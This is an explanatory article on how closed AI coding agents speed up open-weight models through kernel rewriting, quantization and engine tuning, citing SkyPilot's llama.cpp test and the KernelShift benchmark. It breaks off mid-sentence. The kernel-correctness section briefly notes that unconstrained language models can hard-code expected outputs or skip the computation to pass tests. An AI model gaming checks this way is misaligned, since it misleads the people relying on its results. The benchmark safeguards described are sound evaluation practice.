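# How closed frontier AI models help improve open-weight models through engineering work

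## What is transferred, and what limits a model on a personal computer

In May 2026 antirez, the creator of the Redis database, released a program that runs the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash on a Mac with 96 or 128 GB of memory. He wrote it in a week with help from OpenAI's closed model GPT 5.5, and he says it would have taken longer without that help.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, or weights. These are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can use them to run the model. This is less than open source in the usual sense, because most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). GPT 5.5 is a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service.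 A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and it can be open or closed. In the cases discussed here, a closed frontier model does engineering work on a less capable open-weight model.

Engineering spillover is an improvement in an open-weight model's speed, memory use or quality that comes from a closed model's work. The closed model may write the program that runs the open model, compress its weights, manage its extra training, or write instructions for it to follow. The closed model usually does this as a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results in a loop.

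A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Spillover is similar, since a faster engine or a smaller copy of the weights, once posted, is about as hard to withdraw as the original model.

### Four routes from closed models to open ones

Open-weight models can also gain on closed ones through distillation, through published research and through theft. What passes across is different each time.

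Distillation transfers the closed model's outputs. A developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one on them, which changes the weaker model's parameters. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

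When a laboratory publishes a method, other people can implement the idea without access to the laboratory's model. Someone who steals a model's parameters, or weights, has the closed model itself and doesn't need to imitate it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, although research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

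Spillover transfers code and know-how. The closed model writes a program or diagnoses why one is slow, and the user keeps and uses the answer. No model has to be trained on it, so the open model's parameters may stay unchanged. The gain lasts after the user's subscription to the closed service ends.

The routes overlap in practice. When a coding agent turns a published paper into working code, the idea comes from the paper and the engineering work comes from the closed model. If an agent runs a fine-tuning job and also writes the training examples, part of its work is distillation. One way to distinguish the routes is by what the user gains: a program, a set of training answers, an idea, or a copy of someone's weights.

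Distillation and engineering work also look different to the developer of the closed model. Anthropic says a distillation campaign is marked by huge volume in a few narrow areas and highly repetitive prompts, and it counted over 16 million such exchanges. By contrast, SkyPilot, a project whose software runs jobs on rented cloud machines, spent about $9 on calls to the closed model when it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve an open-source program for running models. To Anthropic, that would look like a customer optimizing some code.

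### How a model runs on one machine

A model on disk is a file of weights. Its size is the number of weights times the bits used for each, so a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits takes about 14 GB. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and can reduce accuracy. The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and produces output. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

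The engine first processes the prompt, in a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so they go through the model together. For each token, the engine saves intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. In the next stage, decode, the engine produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. With the cache, the engine doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step, but it still has to read the saved keys and values of all earlier tokens each time, as *SweetSpot* (2026) describes.

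For short texts, the cache is small compared with the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, has 15.23 GB of weights and uses 56 KB of cache per token. After 8,192 tokens, the cache takes up 0.47 GB. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, needs more than twice as much cache per token. The cache's size relative to the weights therefore depends on the model's design, and it grows with the length of the conversation.

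Prefill and decode use the same weights but put very different loads on the chip. With a 1,000-token prompt, the engine fetches each weight from memory once during prefill and uses it for all 1,000 tokens, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched. In decode, the engine processes one new token at a time, so it fetches each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for a single user at roughly one to two operations per byte read. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, needs about 206 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). These figures imply that about 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused while decoding for one user.

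A company serving many people avoids much of this by batching, which means reading each weight once and applying it to the next token for every customer in the batch. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the limits for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on Nvidia's A100. A single session, limited by memory, could generate about 145 tokens per second, while the total would be on the order of 10,000 if arithmetic were the only limit. A person with a laptop has no other customers to share the reading with, so memory limits their speed as it does in the single session, and a laptop's memory is slower than the A100's.

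This division holds well enough for one user with a prompt of ordinary length, but it has exceptions. Simulations in *SPAD* (2025) show that prefill also becomes sensitive to memory speed when the prompt is very short, around 64 tokens, or very long, and that decode becomes more limited by arithmetic speed in large batches.

Many recent open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. They divide most of their weights into groups called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The engine skips the other experts, so each token uses only part of the model, but the whole model still has to be stored somewhere.

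### The bound on decode speed

If every token requires the engine to read a certain number of bytes, and memory delivers only so many bytes per second, there is a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the weights used for that token plus the cache.

In SkyPilot's run, for example, the widely used open-source program llama.cpp ran TinyLlama on a rented Intel server with eight virtual processors and no graphics chip. The model has 1.1 billion parameters and was quantized to 606 MiB. It produced about 49 tokens per second. Reading 606 MiB 49 times a second takes about 30 GB/s of bandwidth, which SkyPilot says is close to what the server's memory can deliver. If 30 GB/s were the maximum, no code that reads the whole file for each token could produce more than about 49 tokens per second.

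Claude Code started with the arithmetic anyway. It changed the code to fetch data earlier, unrolled the innermost loop of the multiplication, and moved some calculations out of the loop. These changes each gained between 0.6% and 0.9%, which is within the measurement noise, and a fourth measured 2.8% slower. Three later changes targeted the smaller operations around the multiplications. Two merged repeated passes over the same data, and one divided a conversion step better among the processor's cores. Prefill speed rose from 210.65 to 215.97 tokens per second, a gain of 2.5%. Decode speed rose from 48.90 to 49.33 tokens per second, a gain smaller than the measured spread of the baseline.

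That is the pattern the bound predicts, but 2.5% is weak evidence when readings on the shared servers varied by up to 30% between runs. Apple's comparison of two of its laptop chips is much clearer, because the M5 adds new units for matrix multiplication but has only 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 (153 GB/s against 120). With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner, depending on the model, and later tokens 19% to 27% faster. The added arithmetic capacity greatly sped up prefill, while decode improved by a little less than the bandwidth did. Better arithmetic code likewise helps when the chip is busy calculating but does little when it is waiting for memory.

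Software can still speed up decode, because engines often run well below the bound. Chen timed Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits on several Nvidia chips. Decode reached about 81% of the bound on the L4, whose memory delivers 300 GB/s, but 27% on the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth. A good part of the H100's shortfall arises because the processor has to launch many small kernels (a kernel is a program for one computation on a particular chip), and the launches take time however fast the memory is. Recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it made decode 1.26 times faster on the H100 and 1.03 times faster on the L4.

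Better software may still speed up decoding on personal computers, even though their bandwidth is closer to the L4's. *Best-in-Class LLM Inference on Apple Silicon via Native Metal* reports that an engine called BaseRT decodes 1.15 to 1.56 times faster than llama.cpp on an Apple M4 Pro, though these figures come from BaseRT's own developers. If the largest figure is right and both engines read the same number of bytes, llama.cpp was running at no more than 64% of the bound on the model with the largest speedup, since BaseRT cannot have exceeded that bound.

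The other way to speed up decode is to move the ceiling, by reading fewer bytes for each token. Apple's table of memory use shows what that is worth. Qwen3-8B takes 17.46 GB at 16 bits and 5.61 GB at 4 bits. If the engine reads nearly all of that for every token, the M5's bandwidth allows about 9 tokens per second in the first case and about 27 in the second. A mixture-of-experts model does better still. Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits fills 17.31 GB, almost the same as the uncompressed 8B model, but uses only 3 billion parameters per token, or about 1.5 GB. Its ceiling on the same laptop is around 100 tokens per second. (These are ceilings worked out from the sizes; nobody measured them as speeds.)

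Compressing a model's weights speeds it up only if the kernels can handle the compressed format quickly. Chen tried three ways of running Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits on the L4, each of which should have cut the weight traffic to about a quarter. The 16-bit version took 62.32 milliseconds per token. One 4-bit version was barely faster at 59.36, another took 45.24, and the third, whose kernels suit the L4's generation of chip, took 17.36.

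Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those consistent with its own predictions. The benefit depends on how often the small model is right. Microsoft uses this method in Phi Silica, a small model built into some Windows laptops, as Shivam reports in *Perplexity may have a way to run LLMs on consumer hardware*.

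### Three kinds of gain

A claim that somebody "improved" an open model on a laptop can mean at least three things, and different work lies behind each.

| Gain | Work that produces it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same model runs faster | Better kernels, engine settings, speculative decoding | Tokens per second, separately for prefill and decode, with the same weights on the same machine |
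| A larger model fits on the same machine | Quantization, reading weights from disk as needed | Peak memory use, speed, and accuracy against the uncompressed model |
| The same model answers better | Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), written instructions, better tools around the model | Scores on tasks that played no part in the tuning |

People often mistake the second gain for one of the others. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how the developer Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory. The model took up 209 GB on disk, or 120 GB after further compression. Woods gave Claude Code a 2023 Apple paper on keeping a model in flash storage and fetching parts of it on demand. Claude then ran 90 experiments and wrote the code, which keeps about 5.5 GB of the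 model in memory and fetches the experts required for each token from the laptop's drive.

The model ran slowly, at a little over 5.5 tokens per second, but it would not otherwise have run on that machine at all. Woods had also changed the model by storing its experts at 2 bits and cutting the number used per token from ten to four, both of which reduce the bytes to be read. In its write-up, Claude called the 2-bit output indistinguishable from 4-bit output in its evaluations, which Willison found thinly described. The 2-bit version was faster, but Woods later discovered that it broke tool calling, the ability to operate other programs in the required format. He went back to 4 bits for the experts, and speed fell to 4.36 tokens per second.

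So quantization can affect all three gains at once. It frees memory for a larger model and raises the maximum decode speed, but it may make the answers worse. Fine-tuning, in its basic form, changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the tuned model needs the same memory and runs at the same speed. Written instructions leave the weights unchanged but add tokens to the prompt, which makes prefill take longer and the cache grow.

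A user can also get better answers without any model improving. antirez writes that he now gives a local model serious work he would normally have given to Claude or GPT. He credits DeepSeek's release of a strong and fast model, a compression recipe that works well on it, and years of experience in the local AI community. He says GPT 5.5 let him put that experience to use sooner.

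## Writing faster kernels for an existing inference engine

Engines such as llama.cpp spend most of their running time in a few kernels. According to SkyPilot, matrix multiplication alone takes about 95% of it. A closed model can therefore speed up an open one by rewriting a small part of an existing engine. This doesn't change the open model's weights, or its answers apart from rounding differences.

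### The optimization loop

A coding agent works on kernels in a loop. It profiles the engine by running it and recording how long each part takes. Then it changes the code, compiles it, checks that the output is still right, and times it. The agent keeps the change if the engine got faster, and otherwise reverts it and tries something else. Somebody may then submit the changes it kept to the engine's maintainers, who decide whether to merge them into the public version.

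Profiling decides where the effort goes. The system that Zeng, Yang and colleagues describe in *LLM4LLM* (2026) gives every replaceable part *m* of a model a score:

s(m) = Σ ω(p) × t(m, p) ÷ T(p), summed over the phases p

The phases are prefill and decode. t(m, p) is the time the part takes in a phase, T(p) is the length of the whole phase, and ω(p) is the weight of that phase in the user's workload. A part that takes 60% of prefill and 20% of decode scores 0.30 if decode has three times the weight of prefill. The same part scores 0.50 for a user who mostly feeds in long documents, if prefill has three times the weight of decode.

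An agent speeds up a kernel with ordinary code changes. It may merge several passes over the same data into one, cut the data into blocks that fit in the processor's fast cache, or use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip designer Arm, attributes most of the gain on ordinary processors to vector instructions. When the researchers forbade one agent to call these instructions directly and left the compiler to add them, its kernels fell from 1.07 to 0.30 times the speed of expert code.

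Compiling catches many errors with little effort, but it slows down experiments on a large program. Each of SkyPilot's experiments took about five minutes, two to build llama.cpp and three to run the benchmark.

Tests of a kernel's correctness have to allow small errors, because computers round when they add and multiply fractions, and a correct kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. For some matrix multiplications, Huang and colleagues require at least 98% of the output numbers to lie within set tolerances of the reference. For many others, including those in 4-bit formats, they require the total error to be small compared with the output. A kernel that fails on any test input scores zero. They also hide the test inputs from the agent to guard against cheating. Zeng and colleagues note that language models, if nothing constrains them, can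 produce kernels that hard-code the expected outputs or skip the computation.

Timing needs similar care. Huang and colleagues run each kernel on a single core, discard 10 warm-up samples and use the fastest of the next 50. With this method, timing the same code again changes the result by only 0.2%. Running the agent again from the start changes the score of a typical kernel by about 10%, because the agent writes different code each time.

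The rule for keeping or reverting a change matters because a loop that only repairs its latest attempt can get stuck. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 100 tasks in the second level of KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips. They measured speedups against PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, in its "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time. Ten rounds of repairing one attempt produced correct code for every task, but the average speedup was 1.00, meaning no overall gain. Ten independent attempts produced correct code for only 75 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.23. The system in *LLM4LLM* restarts the agent at intervals with a short summary of what it has learned, and its average speedup was 2.15 with 15 attempts per task.

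One task shows why restarting helps. PyTorch took 8.23 milliseconds to run a matrix multiplication followed by several smaller steps. Without restarts, the agent kept refining a kernel that covered only the last few steps, and reduced the time to 8.01 milliseconds. With restarts, it wrote a single kernel for the multiplication and everything after it, which took 1.42 milliseconds.

### SkyPilot's test on llama.cpp

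SkyPilot gave Claude Code four rented servers and asked it to make llama.cpp faster on machines without a GPU. The agent ran more than 30 experiments in about three hours, and the final code included five of its changes. The work cost about $29, $20 for the servers and $9 for calls to the model.

The agent's first experiments, on the arithmetic of matrix multiplication, failed because memory bandwidth was the bottleneck in decode. The agent was working only from the source code, which doesn't give the speed of the server's memory. An experienced engineer would probably have checked that speed before changing the arithmetic, but the agent recognized the limit only after its first four attempts had failed.

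The agent also tried optimizations that the compiler and the chip were already doing. In one later experiment, it stored some values to avoid loading them three times, but the speed didn't change because the compiler had already removed the duplicate loads. In another, it fetched data before it was needed, which the processor was already doing.

SkyPilot had the agent read between waves of experiments. The agent searched for papers on merging operations and studied rival engines, including ik_llama.cpp, a fork (a separately maintained copy) of llama.cpp that focuses on speed. The rival engines and llama.cpp's own code for other kinds of chips were more useful than the papers. The agent noticed that the code for Nvidia's and Apple's graphics chips merged a normalization step with the multiplication that follows it, while the code for ordinary processors ran them one after the other. If it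 had read only the processor code, it would have had no reason to suspect that this merge was missing.

The fusion behind SkyPilot's headline result is in attention, the operation in which a model compares the current token with the earlier ones. Each comparison produces a score. llama.cpp already had an option called flash attention, which computes the scores in small blocks. For each block, the processor code went through the scores three times:

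```
pass 1:   score[i] ← score[i] × scale
pass 2:   score[i] ← score[i] + mask[i]
pass 3:   largest  ← max(largest, score[i])
```

The mask rules out tokens that the model must not look at, and a later step uses the largest score to keep the numbers in range. The agent did all of this in one pass:

```
one pass: x        ← score[i] × scale + mask[i]
          score[i] ← x
          largest  ← max(largest, x)
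```

The old code reads each score three times and writes it twice. The new code reads and writes each score once, and it handles eight scores per instruction.

SkyPilot reports that, with flash attention on, the changed program decoded 15% faster on the Intel server and 5% faster on an Arm server. The Intel server's tokens-per-second measurements provide little support for the 15% figure.

| Program | Flash attention | Prefill | Decode |
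|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | 210.65 ± 0.64 | 48.90 ± 0.50 |
| Original | on | 241.24 ± 2.24 | 41.37 ± 19.24 |
| With the agent's changes | on | 244.22 ± 1.78 | 47.62 ± 0.59 |

The 15% gain is the increase from 41.37 to 47.62 tokens per second. But the spread of the lower figure is 47% of its average, and SkyPilot itself advises trusting only results with a spread below 2%. The average comes from five runs. Four runs at about 50 tokens per second and one at about 7, perhaps slowed by another customer's program on the same machine, would produce the same average and spread. In that case, the original program would normally have been faster than the changed one. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether this happened. They do show that the changed program with flash attention on decoded slightly more slowly than the original with it off.

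The Arm result has the same weakness, since its baseline was 94.07 ± 19.87. SkyPilot says readers should treat the exact percentages with caution but is confident about the direction. It also counts the smaller spread after the change as a benefit, which it attributes to merged passes disturbing the cache less. That is possible, but interference from other users' jobs on the same machine seems a simpler explanation, since the original program had a spread of only 0.50 with flash attention off. The prefill results are steadier. Switching on the existing option increased speed by about 14.5%, and the agent's changes added 1.2%.

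These results come from SkyPilot's own test of a method it promotes, and nobody outside the company has reviewed them. SkyPilot also reports mistakes that matter for anyone who wants to leave such an agent unattended. The agent wrote its own benchmark script, which misread llama.cpp's output and reported 14 tokens per second when the real figure was 52. Several experiments ran against that false baseline before SkyPilot's people noticed.

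The other mistake was in the merged normalization. The new kernel no longer stored an intermediate result, and the agent hadn't checked whether another part of the model used it. If one did, the program would have read uninitialized memory, which a speed test can easily miss. The agent found the error when it reviewed its changes against the project's conventions, and it replaced its check with one that the code for other chips already used.

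### Agents against expert code

KernelShift is a better basis for judging agents because it has many kernels, controlled timing and a comparison with code written by specialists. Huang and colleagues took 99 kernels from four public collections: ncnn, Tencent's engine for running neural networks on phones; llama.cpp; SIMD Loops, Arm's handwritten loops for its vector instructions; and KleidiAI, Arm's library of kernels tuned for its own chips. The agent receives each kernel as plain C++ loops, without the expert version. It can make up to 40 tool calls, each of which compiles the code, tests and times it on the real chip, or displays the compiler's machine instructions.

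The score for a kernel is its speedup over the expert version, averaged over *n* hidden test inputs:

s = [ (t₁ expert ÷ t₁ agent) × … × (tₙ expert ÷ tₙ agent) ]^(1/n)

The score is the geometric mean of the agent's speedups over the expert's kernel across the test inputs, so a kernel that runs twice as fast on one input and half as fast on another scores 1. A score of 2 means the agent's kernel typically takes half the expert's time. For the ncnn and llama.cpp kernels, the sizes of the test inputs come from real runs of image and language models.

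The main comparison used 79 of the kernels on Amazon's Graviton3, an Arm server chip. Claude Code with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 got these results:

| Expert code | Kernels | Agent's speed (expert = 1) | Kernels where the agent won | Compiler's best speed (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 23 | 2.57 | 96% | 0.23 |
| llama.cpp | 26 | 1.78 | 73% | 0.13 |
| SIMD Loops | 24 | 1.56 | 96% | 0.47 |
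| KleidiAI | 6 | 0.70 | 33% | 0.04 |

An agent using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored highest on ncnn (2.74) and llama.cpp (1.95). No agent matched KleidiAI, Arm's own code, on average. Claude scored 0.70 against it, but this estimate is rough because it covers only six kernels. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.98, which is still entirely below the level of Arm's code.

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code beat llama.cpp's kernels by 78%, but those kernels were far from the best the chip could do. Huang and colleagues calculated a theoretical speed limit for each kernel from the chip's peak arithmetic rate and cache bandwidth. The expert code in ncnn and llama.cpp reached 7% to 8% of that limit, while Claude reached 17% on the ncnn kernels and 14% on llama.cpp's. Arm's specialists reached 43% with KleidiAI, compared with 30% for Claude.

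Agents therefore improve most on the kernels that experts optimized least. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing two speedups for each of the 79 kernels: the expert version's over plain, unvectorized code, and the typical agent version's over the expert version. The rank correlation between them is −0.69, on a scale from 1 (both speedups put the kernels in the same order) to −1 (the order is exactly reversed). llama.cpp's version of one normalization kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and agents' kernels were typically 6 times as fast as that version. llama.cpp's kernels for q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, were already 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents' kernels typically reached only 0.57 to 0.69 of their speed.

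Part of this correlation is built into the arithmetic, because the expert's running time is the denominator of one quantity and the numerator of the other. A slow expert kernel therefore lowers the first and raises the second. If every agent made every kernel exactly ten times faster than plain code, the correlation would be −1. Even so, a large speedup over a library may reflect neglected code in the library more than the agent's skill. Similarly, when SkyPilot tried its method on PostgreSQL, SQLite and other programs that hundreds of people have optimized over decades, the agent's gains were within the noise.

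### New instructions

Chip makers keep adding instructions, and an agent has to recognize when a new one calls for a different kernel design. Arm's older extensions operate on rows of numbers. SME2, a newer extension in Apple's M4, multiplies rows and columns into a block of results at once and keeps the block in dedicated storage, which Arm calls a matrix tile. To use SME2, a program has to switch the processor into a special mode where some familiar instructions don't work.

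Huang and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's closed models, the same 20 KleidiAI tasks on an M4 with different sets of CPU instructions. With only the old vector instructions, its kernels ran at 0.141 times the speed of Arm's SME2 code. Adding the special mode without the tiles lowered that to 0.059, and allowing all of SME2 gave 0.085. So the agent did worse with more powerful instructions available. It often abandoned its old vector code for the new mode, got poor results and ended up with slow code or plain loops. None of its final kernels used the tiles.

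Giving the agent documentation raised the score from 0.083 to 0.130, but only because the agent went back to the old instructions more often. A list of common SME2 mistakes helped more, raising the score to 0.167, although five of the 20 kernels got slower.

Claude Opus 4.8 did better on a set of six SME2 kernels. It used the tiles in 15 of 18 final solutions, while none of the other three models checked used them in more than five. It still averaged only 0.56 of the expert speed, and its results varied widely between runs. In its best documented run, on a matrix multiplication, the first attempt failed to compile and the next two gave wrong answers. The first correct kernel that used tiles ran at 0.37 of the speed of Arm's kernel. Using all four available tiles raised that to 0.80, and reorganizing how the data reached them raised it to 0.94 after 29 tool calls. An agent can evidently learn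 an unfamiliar design by trial and error within 40 calls, but in these tests that happened too rarely to rely on. The models fell well short of Arm's SME2 kernels even though those kernels are public and may have been in their training data.

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A user of an open model cares about the whole program. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, relates the two. If a program spends a share *f* of its time in certain kernels, and those kernels become *k* times faster, then

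whole-program speedup = 1 ÷ [ (1 − f) + f ÷ k ]

Speeding up the kernels doesn't speed up the rest of the program, which therefore limits the total gain. If the kernels account for half of the original running time, even instantaneous kernels would make the program only twice as fast.

Huang and colleagues tested how much carries over. They had Claude Code, this time with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1, write 11 matrix-multiplication kernels for Qwen3.5-4B and seven for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both open-weight models in the q4_K_M format. They put the kernels into llama.cpp on Graviton4, the successor to Graviton3, and compared this version with the original llama.cpp using its own fastest code for that chip.

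With the new kernels, prefill ran 1.30 to 1.57 times faster and decode 1.04 to 1.10 times faster, depending on the model and the number of threads. Quality barely changed as measured by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity went from 9.506 to 9.504 for Qwen and stayed at 7.879 for Llama.

Measured on their own, the new kernels were 1.45 times faster than llama.cpp's for Qwen and 1.62 times faster for Llama. On a single thread, the whole of prefill became 1.395 and 1.568 times faster. If the kernels were as fast inside the model as they were alone, Amdahl's law gives *f* as about 91% for Qwen and 95% for Llama:

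Qwen: 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.91 ÷ 1.45) ≈ 1.39

Llama: 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1.62) ≈ 1.57

These shares are close to SkyPilot's estimate of 95% for matrix multiplication, so nearly all of the kernel gain carried over to prefill. Less of it carries over with 16 threads, where the prefill gains drop to 1.30 and 1.39. With that many threads, Llama's gain also falls as prompts get longer, from 1.39 at 512 tokens to 1.18 at 8,192, because attention, which the agent hadn't rewritten, takes up more of the time.

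The gain in decode is small for a different reason. Matrix multiplication still takes most of the time there, so *f* is probably high, but *k* is close to 1 because decode is limited by bandwidth. If these kernels took 95% of decode time on a single thread, Qwen's overall gain of 1.045 would mean that they had become only about 1.05 times faster. With typical speedups of 1.4 for prefill and 1.05 for decode, a user whose time is evenly divided between the two would see an overall speedup of about 1.2.

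Amdahl's law gives another reason to doubt SkyPilot's reported 15% gain. The changes SkyPilot kept didn't change the matrix multiplications. If everything else took 5% of the time, even eliminating it completely would make the program only 5.3% faster (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053). For a 15% gain, the parts the agent changed would have to take at least 13% of decode time. SkyPilot says that attention takes a bigger share in decode, but it doesn't say how big.

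The calculation for Qwen and Llama assumed that a kernel runs as fast inside a model as it does alone. Zeng and colleagues describe cases where it doesn't. In one, an agent rewrote a layer of an image-recognition model, and the new kernel was much faster in isolation but made the whole model slower. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its input from main memory, which the new kernel did efficiently. In the full model, the preceding layer had just produced the input, so it was still in the cache and the old kernel could read it quickly too.

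A kernel that reads past the end of its data can pass in a small test program but crash the full model, which is worse than a lost speedup. In the test, the neighbouring memory often belongs to the same program, so the read returns a harmless value. In the full model, the same read can land in memory the program isn't allowed to access. A kernel can also be correct and fast but useless for part of the job. For example, an attention kernel written for prefill expects many tokens at once, so the model falls back on the old code during decode, which handles one token at a time.

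Zeng and colleagues deal with this by doing the last test in the running model. They insert each candidate kernel and accept it only if the output is still correct and the user's whole workload gets faster by some minimum amount. This made all ten models they tried faster, with an average speedup of 3.91x on Nvidia's A100 and 6.98x on its H100.

Those averages overstate what most people would gain. The baseline was again PyTorch in eager mode, which is much slower than a dedicated inference engine. The largest speedups, up to 32.8 times, were on Mamba models, which use an alternative to the transformer design of most language models. The four transformers, two Qwen3 and two Llama-2 models, had average speedups of about 2.2 times on the A100 and 2.5 times on the H100. The agent's kernels were competitive with FlashAttention, a library of expertly written attention kernels, in several settings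 and slower in others. The test by Huang and colleagues is a better guide for someone who already runs llama.cpp, since it compared the agent's kernels with llama.cpp's own fast code and still found a worthwhile gain in prefill.

### Getting the code merged

Most users of an open engine download the public version, so they benefit from a faster kernel only if the maintainers merge it. A contributor asks for this with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers review. llama.cpp doesn't accept pull requests written entirely or mostly by AI, according to the instructions in Debian's package of build 8461.

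Contributors may ask an AI how the code is organized, have it review what they wrote, or let it fill in repetitive code they have already planned. They must disclose most uses. The instructions also include rules written for coding agents. An agent asked to implement a feature or fix a bug must not write the code, and should stop, ask questions and point the user to the documentation.

The rules are unclear about code that an AI wrote and a person reworked. The same instructions allow it after extensive human editing, provided that the contributor understands it, can debug it alone and can discuss it with reviewers. But *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the project's general contributor guide, still counts code as AI-generated if an AI wrote the first version and a person edited it later.

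The reasons for the ban have to do with the maintainers' time. Debian's copy of the llama.cpp instructions warns that reviewers may delay or refuse to look at future requests from people who ignore the rules, to save time and avoid mental strain. A fork's copy, which appears to be a later version, keeps the ban and explains more fully that maintainers have to review merged code, integrate it and support it indefinitely. It argues that a request written entirely by AI has no value to them, since they have AI tools as well.

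That argument is strong for kernels. A hand-tuned kernel is hard to read, may contain an error that only appears with another model, and has to be revised when the engine around it changes. Reviewers would have to find problems like SkyPilot's missing check. After the contributor pays $29 and waits three hours for a kernel, the maintainers have to look after it for as long as it stays in the engine.

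SkyPilot's changes wouldn't qualify as they stand, and it had not submitted them when it published its account. It did publish the code, and llama.cpp has a permissive licence, so anyone can apply the changes to their own copy and use or share the result without the maintainers' approval. They then have to keep that copy working as the main project changes, or go without later improvements.

Some kernels belong in a private fork anyway. Each of the 18 kernels in the end-to-end test by Huang and colleagues serves one matrix size in one model. llama.cpp has to run hundreds of models on many chips, so its maintainers would have little use for a separate kernel for each combination. But someone who runs one model on one machine every day can have an agent write kernels for that model and machine.

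The main project can also benefit from an agent's discovery without accepting the agent's code. The policy allows people to use AI to explore the codebase, and the most useful discovery by SkyPilot's agent was that the CPU code lacked a fusion the GPU code already had. A contributor who learned this from an agent could write the missing kernel by hand and submit it, disclosing the AI's help. Improvements have reached llama.cpp from a fork before. According to SkyPilot, ik_llama.cpp had a way of rearranging 4-bit weights that made prefill 2.9 times faster, and the main project adopted it.

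## Choosing and tuning the settings of an inference engine

Users who don't want to maintain a private copy of an engine can often get more speed by changing the engine's existing settings, which they pass as options when they start it. A closed model can help by choosing the options, starting the engine and timing the result, without writing new engine code.

### What a user can set

The user first has to pick an engine. The server engines vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM can run the same model on the same chip at different speeds because they schedule requests differently and use different kernels, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference engine* explains. The choice also matters on small machines. In *High-Performance AI on a Budget*, Fleury ran a 27-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming card. An engine compiled for that card produced 17.9 tokens per second, compared with 14.3 for the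 ready-made program LM Studio.

Most engines then offer some version of these settings:

| Setting | What it controls | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Bits per weight and, separately, bits per number in the cache | Fewer bits can cost accuracy, and the chip may lack fast kernels for the format |
| Batch limits | How many requests and tokens the engine processes in one step | Larger batches raise total output but need more cache and can delay each user |
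| Cache allocation | Memory for keys and values, and how conversations share it | A large cache leaves less room for the weights |
| Prefix caching | Whether to keep the keys and values of an opening that several prompts share | It helps only when prompts repeat |
| Chunked prefill | Whether to read a long prompt in pieces, so that other users' answers can continue meanwhile | It does little for a single user |
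| Speculative decoding | How the engine guesses the next tokens, and how many | Wrong guesses waste work |

These settings interact. For example, storing the cache in fewer bits frees memory for a larger batch, and a larger batch makes speculative decoding less useful because the chip has less idle arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. Six settings with four values each give 4,096 combinations, and testing them all at three minutes each would take more than eight days.

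### Why wrong combinations crash

While poor training settings often just produce a somewhat worse model, a poor combination of engine settings may produce no working server at all. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents set up and tune engines, has many examples of such combinations.

Insufficient memory is a common cause of engine failures. The engine reserves space for the cache when it starts. If the weights, the cache and the working space add up to more than the chip's memory, the engine stops with an error.

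The engine also needs kernels that suit the chosen number format, attention method and chip. If they are missing, it either fails to start or has to compile them, which can take tens of minutes. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels, to speed up prefill. The server then spent so long compiling that it couldn't answer the test requests, and GPT-5.4 eventually stopped using the library.

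Version conflicts with other software can also cause problems. An engine relies on PyTorch and on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and each of the three works only with certain versions of the others. An agent that installs a new attention library may replace a software version that the engine needs.

### A benchmark for agents that tune engines

KernelShift tests one kernel at a time, but *INFERENCEBENCH* requires a whole working server. Each run gives an agent one Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory, the weights of the open-weight model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and two hours. The agent has full control of the machine and access to the internet, but no starter code. It may use any engine, compress the weights or write its own kernels. It can time its server with an evaluation script any number of times, and the researchers score the final server on requests the agent hasn't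 seen.

There are four scenarios, with these maximum lengths in tokens:

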